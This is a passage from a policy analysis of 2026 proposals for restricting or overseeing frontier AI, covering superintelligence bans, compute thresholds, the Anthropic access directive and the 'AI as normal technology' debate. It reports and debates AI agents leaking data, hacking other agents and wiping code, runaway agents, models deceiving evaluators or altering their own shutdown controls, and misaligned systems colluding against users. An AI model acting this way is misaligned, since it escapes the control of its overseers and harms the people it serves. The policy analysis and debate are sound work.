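His two adjectives still apply. Congress can repeal the ban, as it can any law, but the ban sets no condition for ending it. In this respect it is stricter than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which both set conditions for resuming development. Requiring developers to demonstrate safety could have much the same effect as a ban until someone worked out how to do it, but it would give companies a reason to try.

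The bill would at first restrict only the United States, because Congress can bind only people and companies within American jurisdiction. It directs the government to seek international agreements, and the sponsors' summary also lists export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. If Scher and colleagues are right that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, an American ban would delay superintelligence only briefly unless other countries also banned it.

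### Banning self-improvement alone

In November Casar began to promote a smaller measure, a limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI" and told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" would be an important priority for the new Congress. He thought it might even attract Republicans. Unlike the ban on superintelligence, the limit would be temporary, lasting until people had better control of the situation.

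Asked how it would work, he pointed to the existing bill. But as Schlangen notes in Reason, the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. A definition would have to deal with many intermediate cases. An engineer may ask a model to correct a few lines of training code. A team may let AI agents choose and run experiments overnight. In the most extreme case, AI might design and train its successor with nobody checking the work. People fear this last case, but most companies would reach it gradually, and a law has to specify the step at which they must stop. A strict definition would also stop researchers from using AI to study how to make AI safe.

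Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has outlined a more detailed plan, the proposed Human Control Over AI Act (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). It would ban models that recursively improve themselves, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. In Khanna's summary, the ban on changing these controls applies to what a model does, so a model that could change them but never did might remain legal.

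Khanna would place independent auditors in every frontier lab, reporting straight to the agency, because officials cannot enforce rules about conduct inside a lab unless they can see what happens there. The agency would license both training and deployment, regulate the advanced chips that labs use, and set standards for kill switches and isolated test environments. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Employees who disabled safeguards and people who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties. For deployment, prosecutors would have to prove knowledge, which is harder than proving recklessness, the standard in the Sanders–Casar bill.

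Khanna consulted AI safety nonprofits, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His plan is milder than the institute's draft treaty because it would let a company get permission to continue. It also relies on regulators being able to recognise a safe design, and Scher and colleagues doubt that they can.

ControlAI's British bill targets superintelligence itself. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the British and American efforts to the fear that powerful systems will escape human control. Marcus's objection to a country acting alone is stronger for the UK than for the US, because the UK has a much smaller share of the world's AI computing power.

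### Freezing data centres instead

Before he turned to superintelligence, Sanders tried to restrict the data centres used for AI. On 25 March 2026 he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. A site would count if its owner used it to develop or run AI models "at scale". It would also count if it could draw more than 20 megawatts and had either liquid cooling or racks that each received at least 20 kilowatts. This second test is easy to apply, but it does not mention AI, so it could also cover a large scientific supercomputer.

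The moratorium would leave existing data centres running. Amazon's site at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40 percent of top speed, it could repeat the largest known training run, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in about three weeks:

700,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second

(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (2.8 × 10²⁰) ≈ 1.8 million seconds, or about 21 days

The bill would therefore limit the growth of computing power in the US, but companies could keep training frontier models in their existing data centres. Better algorithms would make those data centres more productive each year.

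Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws on several subjects and expressly ended the moratorium. The government would have to review AI products before release, partly to protect "the future of humanity". The laws would also have to prevent job displacement, share the industry's wealth with the public, and let affected communities reject new data centres. Data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills or worsen climate change. Most of these conditions have nothing to do with superintelligence, so even proof that advanced AI was safe would not end the moratorium.

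The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries would qualify at first, so foreign buyers would have a strong reason to look for other suppliers.

An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S.2938), uses a compute threshold only to determine which systems must be tested. It would require testing of advanced systems, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Congress Docket notes that the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, subject to approval by Congress, so the threshold need not go out of date. The bill defines superintelligence by its abilities, which LegisLetter's *S. 2938* says include operating autonomously for long periods, matching or exceeding human cognition in most domains, and potentially modifying itself to escape human control.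 A mistake in the compute threshold could lead to unnecessary testing for a developer, a less serious consequence than the prison sentence that could result from a mistake in defining a precursor trait.

### Where the bills stand

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, systems with precursor traits and, temporarily, training at or above 10²⁵ operations | Introduced in September 2026, not passed |
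| Casar's "skinny" bill | Recursive self-improvement | An idea for the next Congress |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Models that improve themselves or alter their own controls | Khanna announced his plan in September 2026 |
| UK superintelligence bill | Superintelligence | Introduced in September 2026, without government support |
| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026 |

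The current US Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce their bills, probably under a president who opposes them. At the UN in September, Donald Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described its development as a race that the US was winning, Roll Call reports. He also said he would now call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" made it sound fake, so in his usage a ban on superintelligence would be a ban on AI.

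## The case for oversight above a compute threshold, without a cap

A government can use training compute to decide which models need oversight without limiting how much compute developers use. Under this middle position, a developer whose training run crosses a threshold must notify a regulator and test the model for dangerous abilities. The test results determine what the developer must do next. A large model that proved harmless could go on sale, and most developers would never come near the threshold.

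Two 2024 papers from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford explain why it makes sense to use compute thresholds this way and where that use should stop. Regulators in the US and the EU were already using thresholds in much the same way.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call training compute an "initial filter" because it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Models trained with more compute generally make fewer prediction errors, which tends to make them more capable, and more capable models can do harm in more ways. But abilities can jump suddenly while errors fall smoothly, and the harm depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself, so any threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

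Compute is still useful because regulators can know it early. Developers plan large training runs in detail, so they can estimate the compute before they start, when there are no models to test or users to count. A cloud company can confirm the figure without seeing the developer's code. The measure is also fairly hard to cheat. A developer might tune a model to get a particular score on a test, but cutting compute without improving the training methods produces a weaker model. The threshold also spares small companies, because training runs above it are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million in 2024, and ten times as much for 10²⁶.

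Supporters of this approach think a rule should be less burdensome when the measure that triggers it is less reliable. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, requiring a notification and some tests wastes little money, but a ban would mean losing the model entirely. They would let compute alone trigger a few precautions, such as protecting a model from theft during training, as long as the developer could drop them if tests showed they were unnecessary.

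Regulators in other fields use thresholds in a similar way. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. Many rules on AI would not be based on compute. Discrimination in hiring, for example, depends on how an employer uses a system, and a small model can produce discriminatory results as easily as a large one.

### What should decide whether a model goes ahead

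Companies also need a rule for their riskiest decisions, such as whether to begin a large training run or release a model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that compute alone should not determine these decisions, because it is too poor a guide to risk.

Ideally, the rule would refer to risk directly, as it does in other industries. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI with anything like that reliability. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend deciding mainly by what a model can do, which is easier to test than risk and closer to it than compute is. They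 would get from one to the other in four steps:

1. Decide how much risk is tolerable, for instance how far AI may increase the chance that terrorists acquire a biological weapon.
2. Map the ways in which a model could contribute to that harm.
3. Identify the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless someone added safeguards.
4. Require any developer whose model reaches that level to add the safeguards before going further.

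The required response could include a pause, so this approach can stop a model. Unlike a compute cap, it would do so because of a capability the model had shown. Its main weakness is that the first three steps rely on guesswork, and companies have an incentive to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable, though they encourage companies to start experimenting with such limits now.

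### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act comes closest to this design. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the provider must notify the European Commission. Unless the provider successfully argues that its model is an exception, it must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider doesn't need the Commission's permission to release the model.

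California and New York have passed their own laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes. Both states set the compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's and require less of developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mainly requires developers to publish information and report incidents, and its heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar but gives developers less time to report incidents. Neither law requires developers to seek approval. A bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, so these laws may not last.

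| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Signed in September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025 |
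| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Notify the government, share safety test results and report on security | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | A classified test of hacking ability | None in law; developers may offer access before release | Signed in June 2026 |

### Washington tests for hacking instead

The last order in the table, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has no compute threshold. It followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. An earlier draft would have asked developers for up to 90 days' access to their models, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The White House dropped that draft in May after Trump reportedly worried that it would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese competitors.

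The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows for up to 30 days before a developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing.

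This is roughly the capability threshold that Koessler and colleagues recommend, without the compute filter that officials would use to decide which models to examine. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the benchmark a sounder basis for reviewing models than Biden's order. But officials can test a model only if its developer volunteers it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model could score low on it and still be able to automate AI research, the ability that most worries people who fear superintelligence.

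Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department took a much blunter step and told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the government's concern to be a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government's letter gave no details that would let outsiders judge how serious it was.

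The legal basis was uncertain too. The department sent a confidential letter telling the company that it needed an export licence, a method it often uses for chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the letter's breadth unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a foreigner's question exports a model, because the user never receives its parameters.

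The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models returned the next day. Anthropic had added filters that block the techniques in question 99.9 percent of the time, CyberScoop reports, and a federal testing centre had checked them. The company expected the filters to mistakenly flag harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government access to models before release, according to GovConWire.

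### Has oversight already become licensing?

This affected OpenAI within two weeks. On 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said the government had requested this. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare. He had made the argument at length in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He says no single step created a licence, but a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products will find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request. The administration reportedly finished its framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. Conner worries that a president could secretly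 give one political party early access to a model, or hold back a company's release to help a competitor.

Critics of AI regulation in general had predicted something similar. Loesel's *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (2026) warned in May that a regulatory choke point becomes a tool of political power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the voluntary testing in Trump's order as really a system of preapproval, a prediction its writer made when the order was signed and considered correct by late June. On this view, a threshold introduced to prompt questions ends up making companies wait for permission.

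The events of June support the worry about government power, but they are weaker evidence against compute thresholds. Officials put pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI by using broad discretion under a law written for exports, and no compute threshold was involved. The EU has a threshold and detailed duties, but its law lets developers release a model without waiting for approval. A public rule with a right of appeal might have protected Anthropic better than having no rule did. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

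Companies instead signed another set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company that missed these dates would not be breaking the law, although after June it might still expect trouble.

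### Building the brakes

Oversight can be a way to manage each new model, but it can also prepare governments to stop development altogether. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, calls this "building the brakes", by which he means giving society the option to slow or halt AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it.

Carlsmith starts from the premise that safety research takes time. He argues that anyone who admits there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only by slowing down should want to be able to slow down in them. This will not persuade someone who thinks those scenarios are far-fetched, and Carlsmith does not try to. He is addressing people who accept the danger but think restraint is hopeless.

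Many of them assume that rival countries will race whatever happens. Carlsmith answers with a hypothetical example. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first and 60 percent if its rival does, but only 10 percent if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, you have a reason to race too. If the rival is holding back, racing raises the chance of extinction by 40 percentage points, and winning may not be worth that. Each side does best by matching the other, so its choice depends on whether it believes the other might hold back. Carlsmith acknowledges that the example fails if one government does not believe in the danger.

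Within a single country, he would require developers to give a neutral regulator a safety case, a detailed argument that their next step is safe enough. Going ahead without approval would be illegal. He compares this with nuclear power and commercial flight, where regulators certify machines but don't build them. Companies could still compete and keep their methods secret from one another.

This is a licence, which is much stricter than a duty to notify and test, and sceptics who fear that oversight leads to licensing could fairly cite it. Carlsmith answers that a private company taking a meaningful risk with everyone's life should have to prove at least as much as an airline does.

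By his standard, the US had only a poor brake in June. The government showed that it could cut off public access to a model within hours, but Anthropic mentioned no limit on training new models in its account of the directive. A dangerous system might do harm inside the company before any release, so a brake designed for loss of control would also have to work on training and internal use.

An international version would be harder to set up. A safety case for a frontier model would contain the developer's most valuable secrets, and the US would expect any Chinese inspector to pass them on. Carlsmith still thinks a large coalition could use controls on compute to hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years. He doubts it could do so for decades, mainly because governments would struggle to verify that nobody was improving algorithms in secret.

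### If nobody can make the safety case

Advocates of a halt think this kind of oversight misses the main problem. Tests can show that a model knows how to hack a bank, but Scher and colleagues believe that no inspector could tell a safe superintelligence from a dangerous one. If so, an honest regulator would have to reject every application, and a regulator under commercial pressure might approve one that looked convincing. Advocates of a halt also fear that if governments wait for a test to reveal danger, they may by then have lost the means to stop development.

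The first half of this objection is weaker against Carlsmith's system, because if every developer had to prove safety and none could, development would halt without a law ordering it to. Under a system that only requires developers to notify and test, a model that passed every test for known dangers could go ahead even if nobody had proved it safe. The objection is therefore strongest against the laws now in force, which do not require developers to prove safety.

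Carlsmith also disagrees with some halt advocates about how much proof of safety to demand. Waiting is risky too if safe superintelligence could prevent many deaths. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the world's 8 billion. Even if superintelligence would end all those deaths, a year's delay would be worth it for people now alive if it cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. He thinks each of the first few years of a delay could easily cut the risk by that much, because researchers would solve the easier problems first. Later years might not, so he would have regulators keep comparing the risk of going ahead with the risk of waiting, rather than wait for near certainty.

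## The case that the controls are premature: resilience instead of restriction

People have argued for at least ten years that it is too early to make policy about superintelligence. The US government's National Science and Technology Council's report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". The council thought machines were very unlikely to match human intelligence across the board within 20 years. Until then, it said, the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems it could already see, and fund research on the rest. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes President Obama, who also thought general AI was a long way off but saw "some prudence in thinking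 about benchmarks" that would show it coming.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, told the Financial Times in October 2023 that regulating leading AI models would be like regulating the jet airline industry in 1925, before anyone had invented jet planes. According to Today in the Markets, which reposted the interview, he called the debate on existential risk "very premature" until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* also quotes him calling regulation of AI research and development "incredibly counterproductive".

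The 2016 forecast has ten years left to run, but one of the main reasons for it no longer holds. The committee observed that decades of attempts to turn narrow systems into general ones had made little progress, but companies now sell models that do many kinds of task. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) argues, much as LeCun does, that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. He may be right, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so a government that waits for a design before imposing controls might act too late.

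According to *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026), safety fears have taken over the policy debate at least once a year since the 2023 pause letter. Alarm rose again in September 2026 after the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The most developed case against drastic controls does not depend on AI staying weak, so it is harder to refute with such events.

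### From capability to power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they deny that this must end in a loss of control. They call AI "normal" because they expect its largest effects to take decades to arrive, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and repeat in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean minor.

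Narayanan and Kapoor begin by distinguishing an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. A system that can plan a perfect bank robbery is harmless if it has no access to money or machines and nobody to carry out the plan. They would concentrate on denying AI systems power. Many people who fear superintelligence concentrate instead on giving it the right goals, because they assume that a sufficiently capable system will acquire power whatever anyone does.

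In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. This prediction addresses the worry that a system could talk people into giving it what it needs. They make the same prediction about forecasting events such as elections. Computers beat people at chess partly because they calculate so fast, but chance limits how well anyone can forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to that limit.

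They also expect organisations to hand over power slowly. They and their colleagues examined about 50 kinds of software that predict how individual people will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most used decades-old statistical methods. This caution is often sensible. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to rearrange their factories around it.

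Slow adoption leaves time to build controls. Training a model to have good goals is only one of them. An operator can also restrict a system to the files its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible, or install a circuit breaker that stops it when it crosses a limit. Companies also learn from small failures. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before putting a similar system in charge of anything important.

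A system might behave well in these early trials and badly once it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", because developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help catch it. This is probably the most disputed step in the argument, because trial and error works only if the early trials reveal how the system will behave later.

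They present this as the most likely course of events, not a certainty. They doubt that experts with such different assumptions will ever agree, and they think estimates of the probability of catastrophe are too weakly supported to settle policy. They therefore argue that governments should prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, whichever side is right. Some of these measures would reduce uncertainty, for instance by funding research into how criminals use AI. Others would build resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Three of their four groups of resilience policies easily meet the standard of helping or doing no harm in either case.

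| Aim | Examples | If a superintelligence is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen society in general | Protect the free press and fair labour markets | Still worth doing |
| Build the capacity to respond | Hire technical experts into government, require transparency, fund research on risks | Still worth doing |
| Prepare for specific harms | Set up early warning systems, require incident reports, protect whistleblowers | Still worth doing |
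| Spread AI and its oversight more widely | Encourage open model releases, competition and several regulators | Might make it harder to control |

They recommend pursuing the last group cautiously and being ready to change course. Advocates of a halt would object most to open releases, because nobody can recall a published model.

### How restriction could backfire

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, including licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models. They concede that if a superintelligence is coming, such policies look appealing and may be necessary. But they think the same policies would make society less safe if AI is a normal technology.

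"AI as Normal Technology" argues that restrictions would make society less resilient, partly because fewer companies would make models. If most hospitals and banks relied on the same two or three models, a single flaw could expose them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Restrictions would also take useful tools from defenders, while determined attackers could train their own models. Fewer outside researchers could study the best models. Market power would also become more concentrated, which would worsen many of the harms the paper predicts from AI as a normal technology.

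Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that measures against biased AI might fail the same test, even though Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to take bias seriously.

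These arguments are strongest against a licence that only rich companies can afford. They have much less force against a duty to report or test, since Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour transparency rules. An international cap on training would not obviously favour the leading companies either, because it would stop them first. The AI Futures Project says it does not want to ban open models while leaving corporate AI alone, and that a treaty to slow everyone down could reduce both the concentration of power and the danger of losing control.

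### One chokepoint or many defences

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, published in May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) granted that the economic evidence still looked normal. Growth was average, American unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable to automation. But he thought AI that builds better AI would have no precedent. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but they did not turn themselves into fighter jets. He also argued that AI's unforeseen dangers might compel "extraordinary" regulation, including bans on selling some products.

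Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They judge how extraordinary a measure is by asking:

- Does it restrict people because of harm that officials expect, rather than harm that has happened?
- Does the burden fall on people who make a tool, rather than those who misuse it?
- Does it bypass the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration?

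The more often the answer is yes, the stronger the justification should be. The order that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, a month after Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, arguably fits all three descriptions. The Sanders–Casar bill fits the first two but would go through Congress in the ordinary way. Narayanan and Kapoor do not treat every restriction alike. They call export controls on chips "a modest intervention" and thought voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time.

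Narayanan and Kapoor object to nonproliferation mainly because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on enriched uranium, which is very hard to obtain, and even so their work has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. The methods for building AI are widely known, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. To keep a dangerous ability from spreading for longer than that, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. One discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat these controls, and a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

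The comparison with uranium understates the importance of chips, which are a chokepoint while a company is training a new frontier model, but not after someone publishes it. The few months' lag is therefore a strong argument against rationing abilities that leading companies already have. It is a weaker argument against an international halt, which aims to prevent anyone from developing the next set of abilities.

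Narayanan and Kapoor blame weak state capacity for how little governments have done to build resilience. Building it requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and small businesses to act on the advice they receive. The American government does this badly because it has accumulated so many procedures and opportunities for a veto. Restricting a few AI companies is easier because a president can do it alone. It is also morally satisfying, since the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk.

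This explanation is convincing, but it counts against their proposal. A government that cannot organise better defences for hospitals may not be able to choose resilience over restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that federal efforts have been underwhelming, and they warn that policymakers who don't improve may be forced into extraordinary measures that work less well.

### Defending a hospital

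A criminal might use AI to break into a hospital's computers and hold its patient records to ransom. A developer could train its model to refuse to help with crime, but the criminal may ask only for a friendly, persuasive email, and nothing in that request shows whether the email will be used to sell equipment or steal passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put most of the defences outside the model. The table applies their approach to each stage of the attack and adds ordinary precautions for recovering afterwards.

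| What the attacker does | What would help |
|---|---|
| Studies the staff on social media and chooses a target | Training staff to distrust strangers who seem well informed |
| Sends a convincing email with a link to a fake login page | Email filters and browser warnings |
| Uses a stolen password | A second login check, and accounts that open only the records each job requires |
| Exploits a flaw in the hospital's software | Rewards for people who report flaws, AI-assisted testing and fast repairs |
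| Locks the patient records | Offline backups, and practice at working without computers |

Any one of these can fail without exposing the whole hospital, and all of them also work against attackers without AI. Software engineers have coped with superhuman tools before. Programs that find security flaws by feeding software huge numbers of strange inputs have long outperformed unaided people. Although anyone could download these programs, they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful. In the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

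Restricting a new model can help if defenders use the time. Suppose a frontier model finds a flaw in hospital software in January, and open-weight models can find it by May. If the software company fixes the flaw and hospitals install the fix by March, the restriction has protected them. If hospitals take a year, they are exposed for eight months, and the restriction has only postponed the attack. Anthropic applied this logic in Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos model so they could secure their software. Narayanan and Kapoor call the project important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies also need help.

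A biological attack could also be stopped at several points. Someone who learns from a chatbot how to make a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments could require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to test these controls by trying to get round them. Resilience depends much more on prevention here than in computing, because recovery is harder. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines overnight, but nobody can update people's immune systems that way. If a contagious pathogen got past the screening, it might spread for months before most people had a vaccine.

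### When the adversary is the AI

The AI Futures Project agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and international cooperation, and describes the two as perhaps 75 percent allies. They disagree mainly about recursive self-improvement. The group expects AI to begin improving itself two to ten years after 2025 and to become capable enough to invalidate most assumptions about its limits.

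The group thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious institutions when they discuss adoption. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis predictor, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without their employers having decided to adopt it. This shows that a general-purpose tool can spread very fast. It is weaker evidence that people are handing over power, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan can ignore the answer.

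The group's stronger objection is that an AI company can use its newest model for research on the day it is ready, without retraining a workforce or persuading a regulator. If self-improvement happens inside the company, slow adoption elsewhere will not delay it. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that the risks come mainly from deploying AI, not developing it, and they expected the automation of AI research to increase gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees that the increase would be gradual, but replies that a continuous increase can still be dangerously steep.

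The group also sees no reason why AI's abilities should stop near the human level. An observer in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Researchers later found amateurs who did better, and then got even better results by combining the amateurs' forecasts. That history does not show how much room for improvement is left, and the group admits that forecasting is one of its opponents' better examples.

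The AI Futures Project thinks the defences in *AI as Normal Technology* would be valuable while AI is near human level, but would fail against a superintelligence working against its users. The project borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens. A good password will protect you from most criminals, but not from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, if it is determined to get you. Spy agencies use good computer security too, but they also have to worry about whether their own staff are loyal. On this view, alignment would have to succeed before AI became superintelligent.

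Resilience assumes that society will survive the first disaster and learn from it. Scher and colleagues, who advocate a halt, doubt that this would be true of a disaster caused by a superintelligence. Stronger defensive AI might not help. The AI Futures Project argues that there is no defence if the attacker's and the defender's systems are both misaligned, because the two might cooperate against the people they work for. The group concedes that defence might be possible if only some systems were misaligned, so a great deal depends on whether different developers make the same mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about relying on too few models also applies here, because competition between ten companies offers little protection if all ten train their models in the same flawed way.

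The group also argues that governments should not discount a risk because it is speculative. In early March 2020, some commentators dismissed the prospect of a global coronavirus pandemic because they thought it relied on too many unproven assumptions. The example is a fair warning against treating uncertainty as safety, but it does not show which precaution to take. Travel restrictions that lasted a few months in 2020 were easier to reverse than a worldwide halt with no end date would be.

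Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious gap, because armed forces buy their most advanced AI from the same companies as everyone else, and fear of falling behind a rival could lead a government to ignore its own safety rules.

### How the argument has fared in 2026

The prediction of slow economic change has held up fairly well. Narayanan points out that many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers, and that they release new versions only moderately faster. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting looks less secure. By mid-2026 the best models forecast better than the median member of the public, though elite human forecasters were still about 20 percent ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's straight-line projection shows the models catching up with them around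 the middle of 2027.

The year's accidents strengthened the case for resilience but weakened the assumption that companies will be careful in handing control to AI. Brian Jackson of the research organisation RAND lists agents that leaked sensitive information, hacked other agents and wiped a company's code. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a survey in which almost a quarter of companies already using AI made at least moderate use of agents, while only one in five had a mature system for governing them. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems with little slack, however good the safety devices. He concludes that a country that recovers well from AI accidents could eventually overtake one that developed the technology first. His scenarios lie between abundance and human extinction, so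 they support resilience but do not show that it would be enough against a superintelligence.

OpenAI's runaway agents are harder to reconcile with *AI as Normal Technology*. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to control them and more expertise than almost any customer, yet it was slow to notice what they were doing. Monitoring eventually worked, and people regained control, but a more capable system might have used the delay more effectively.

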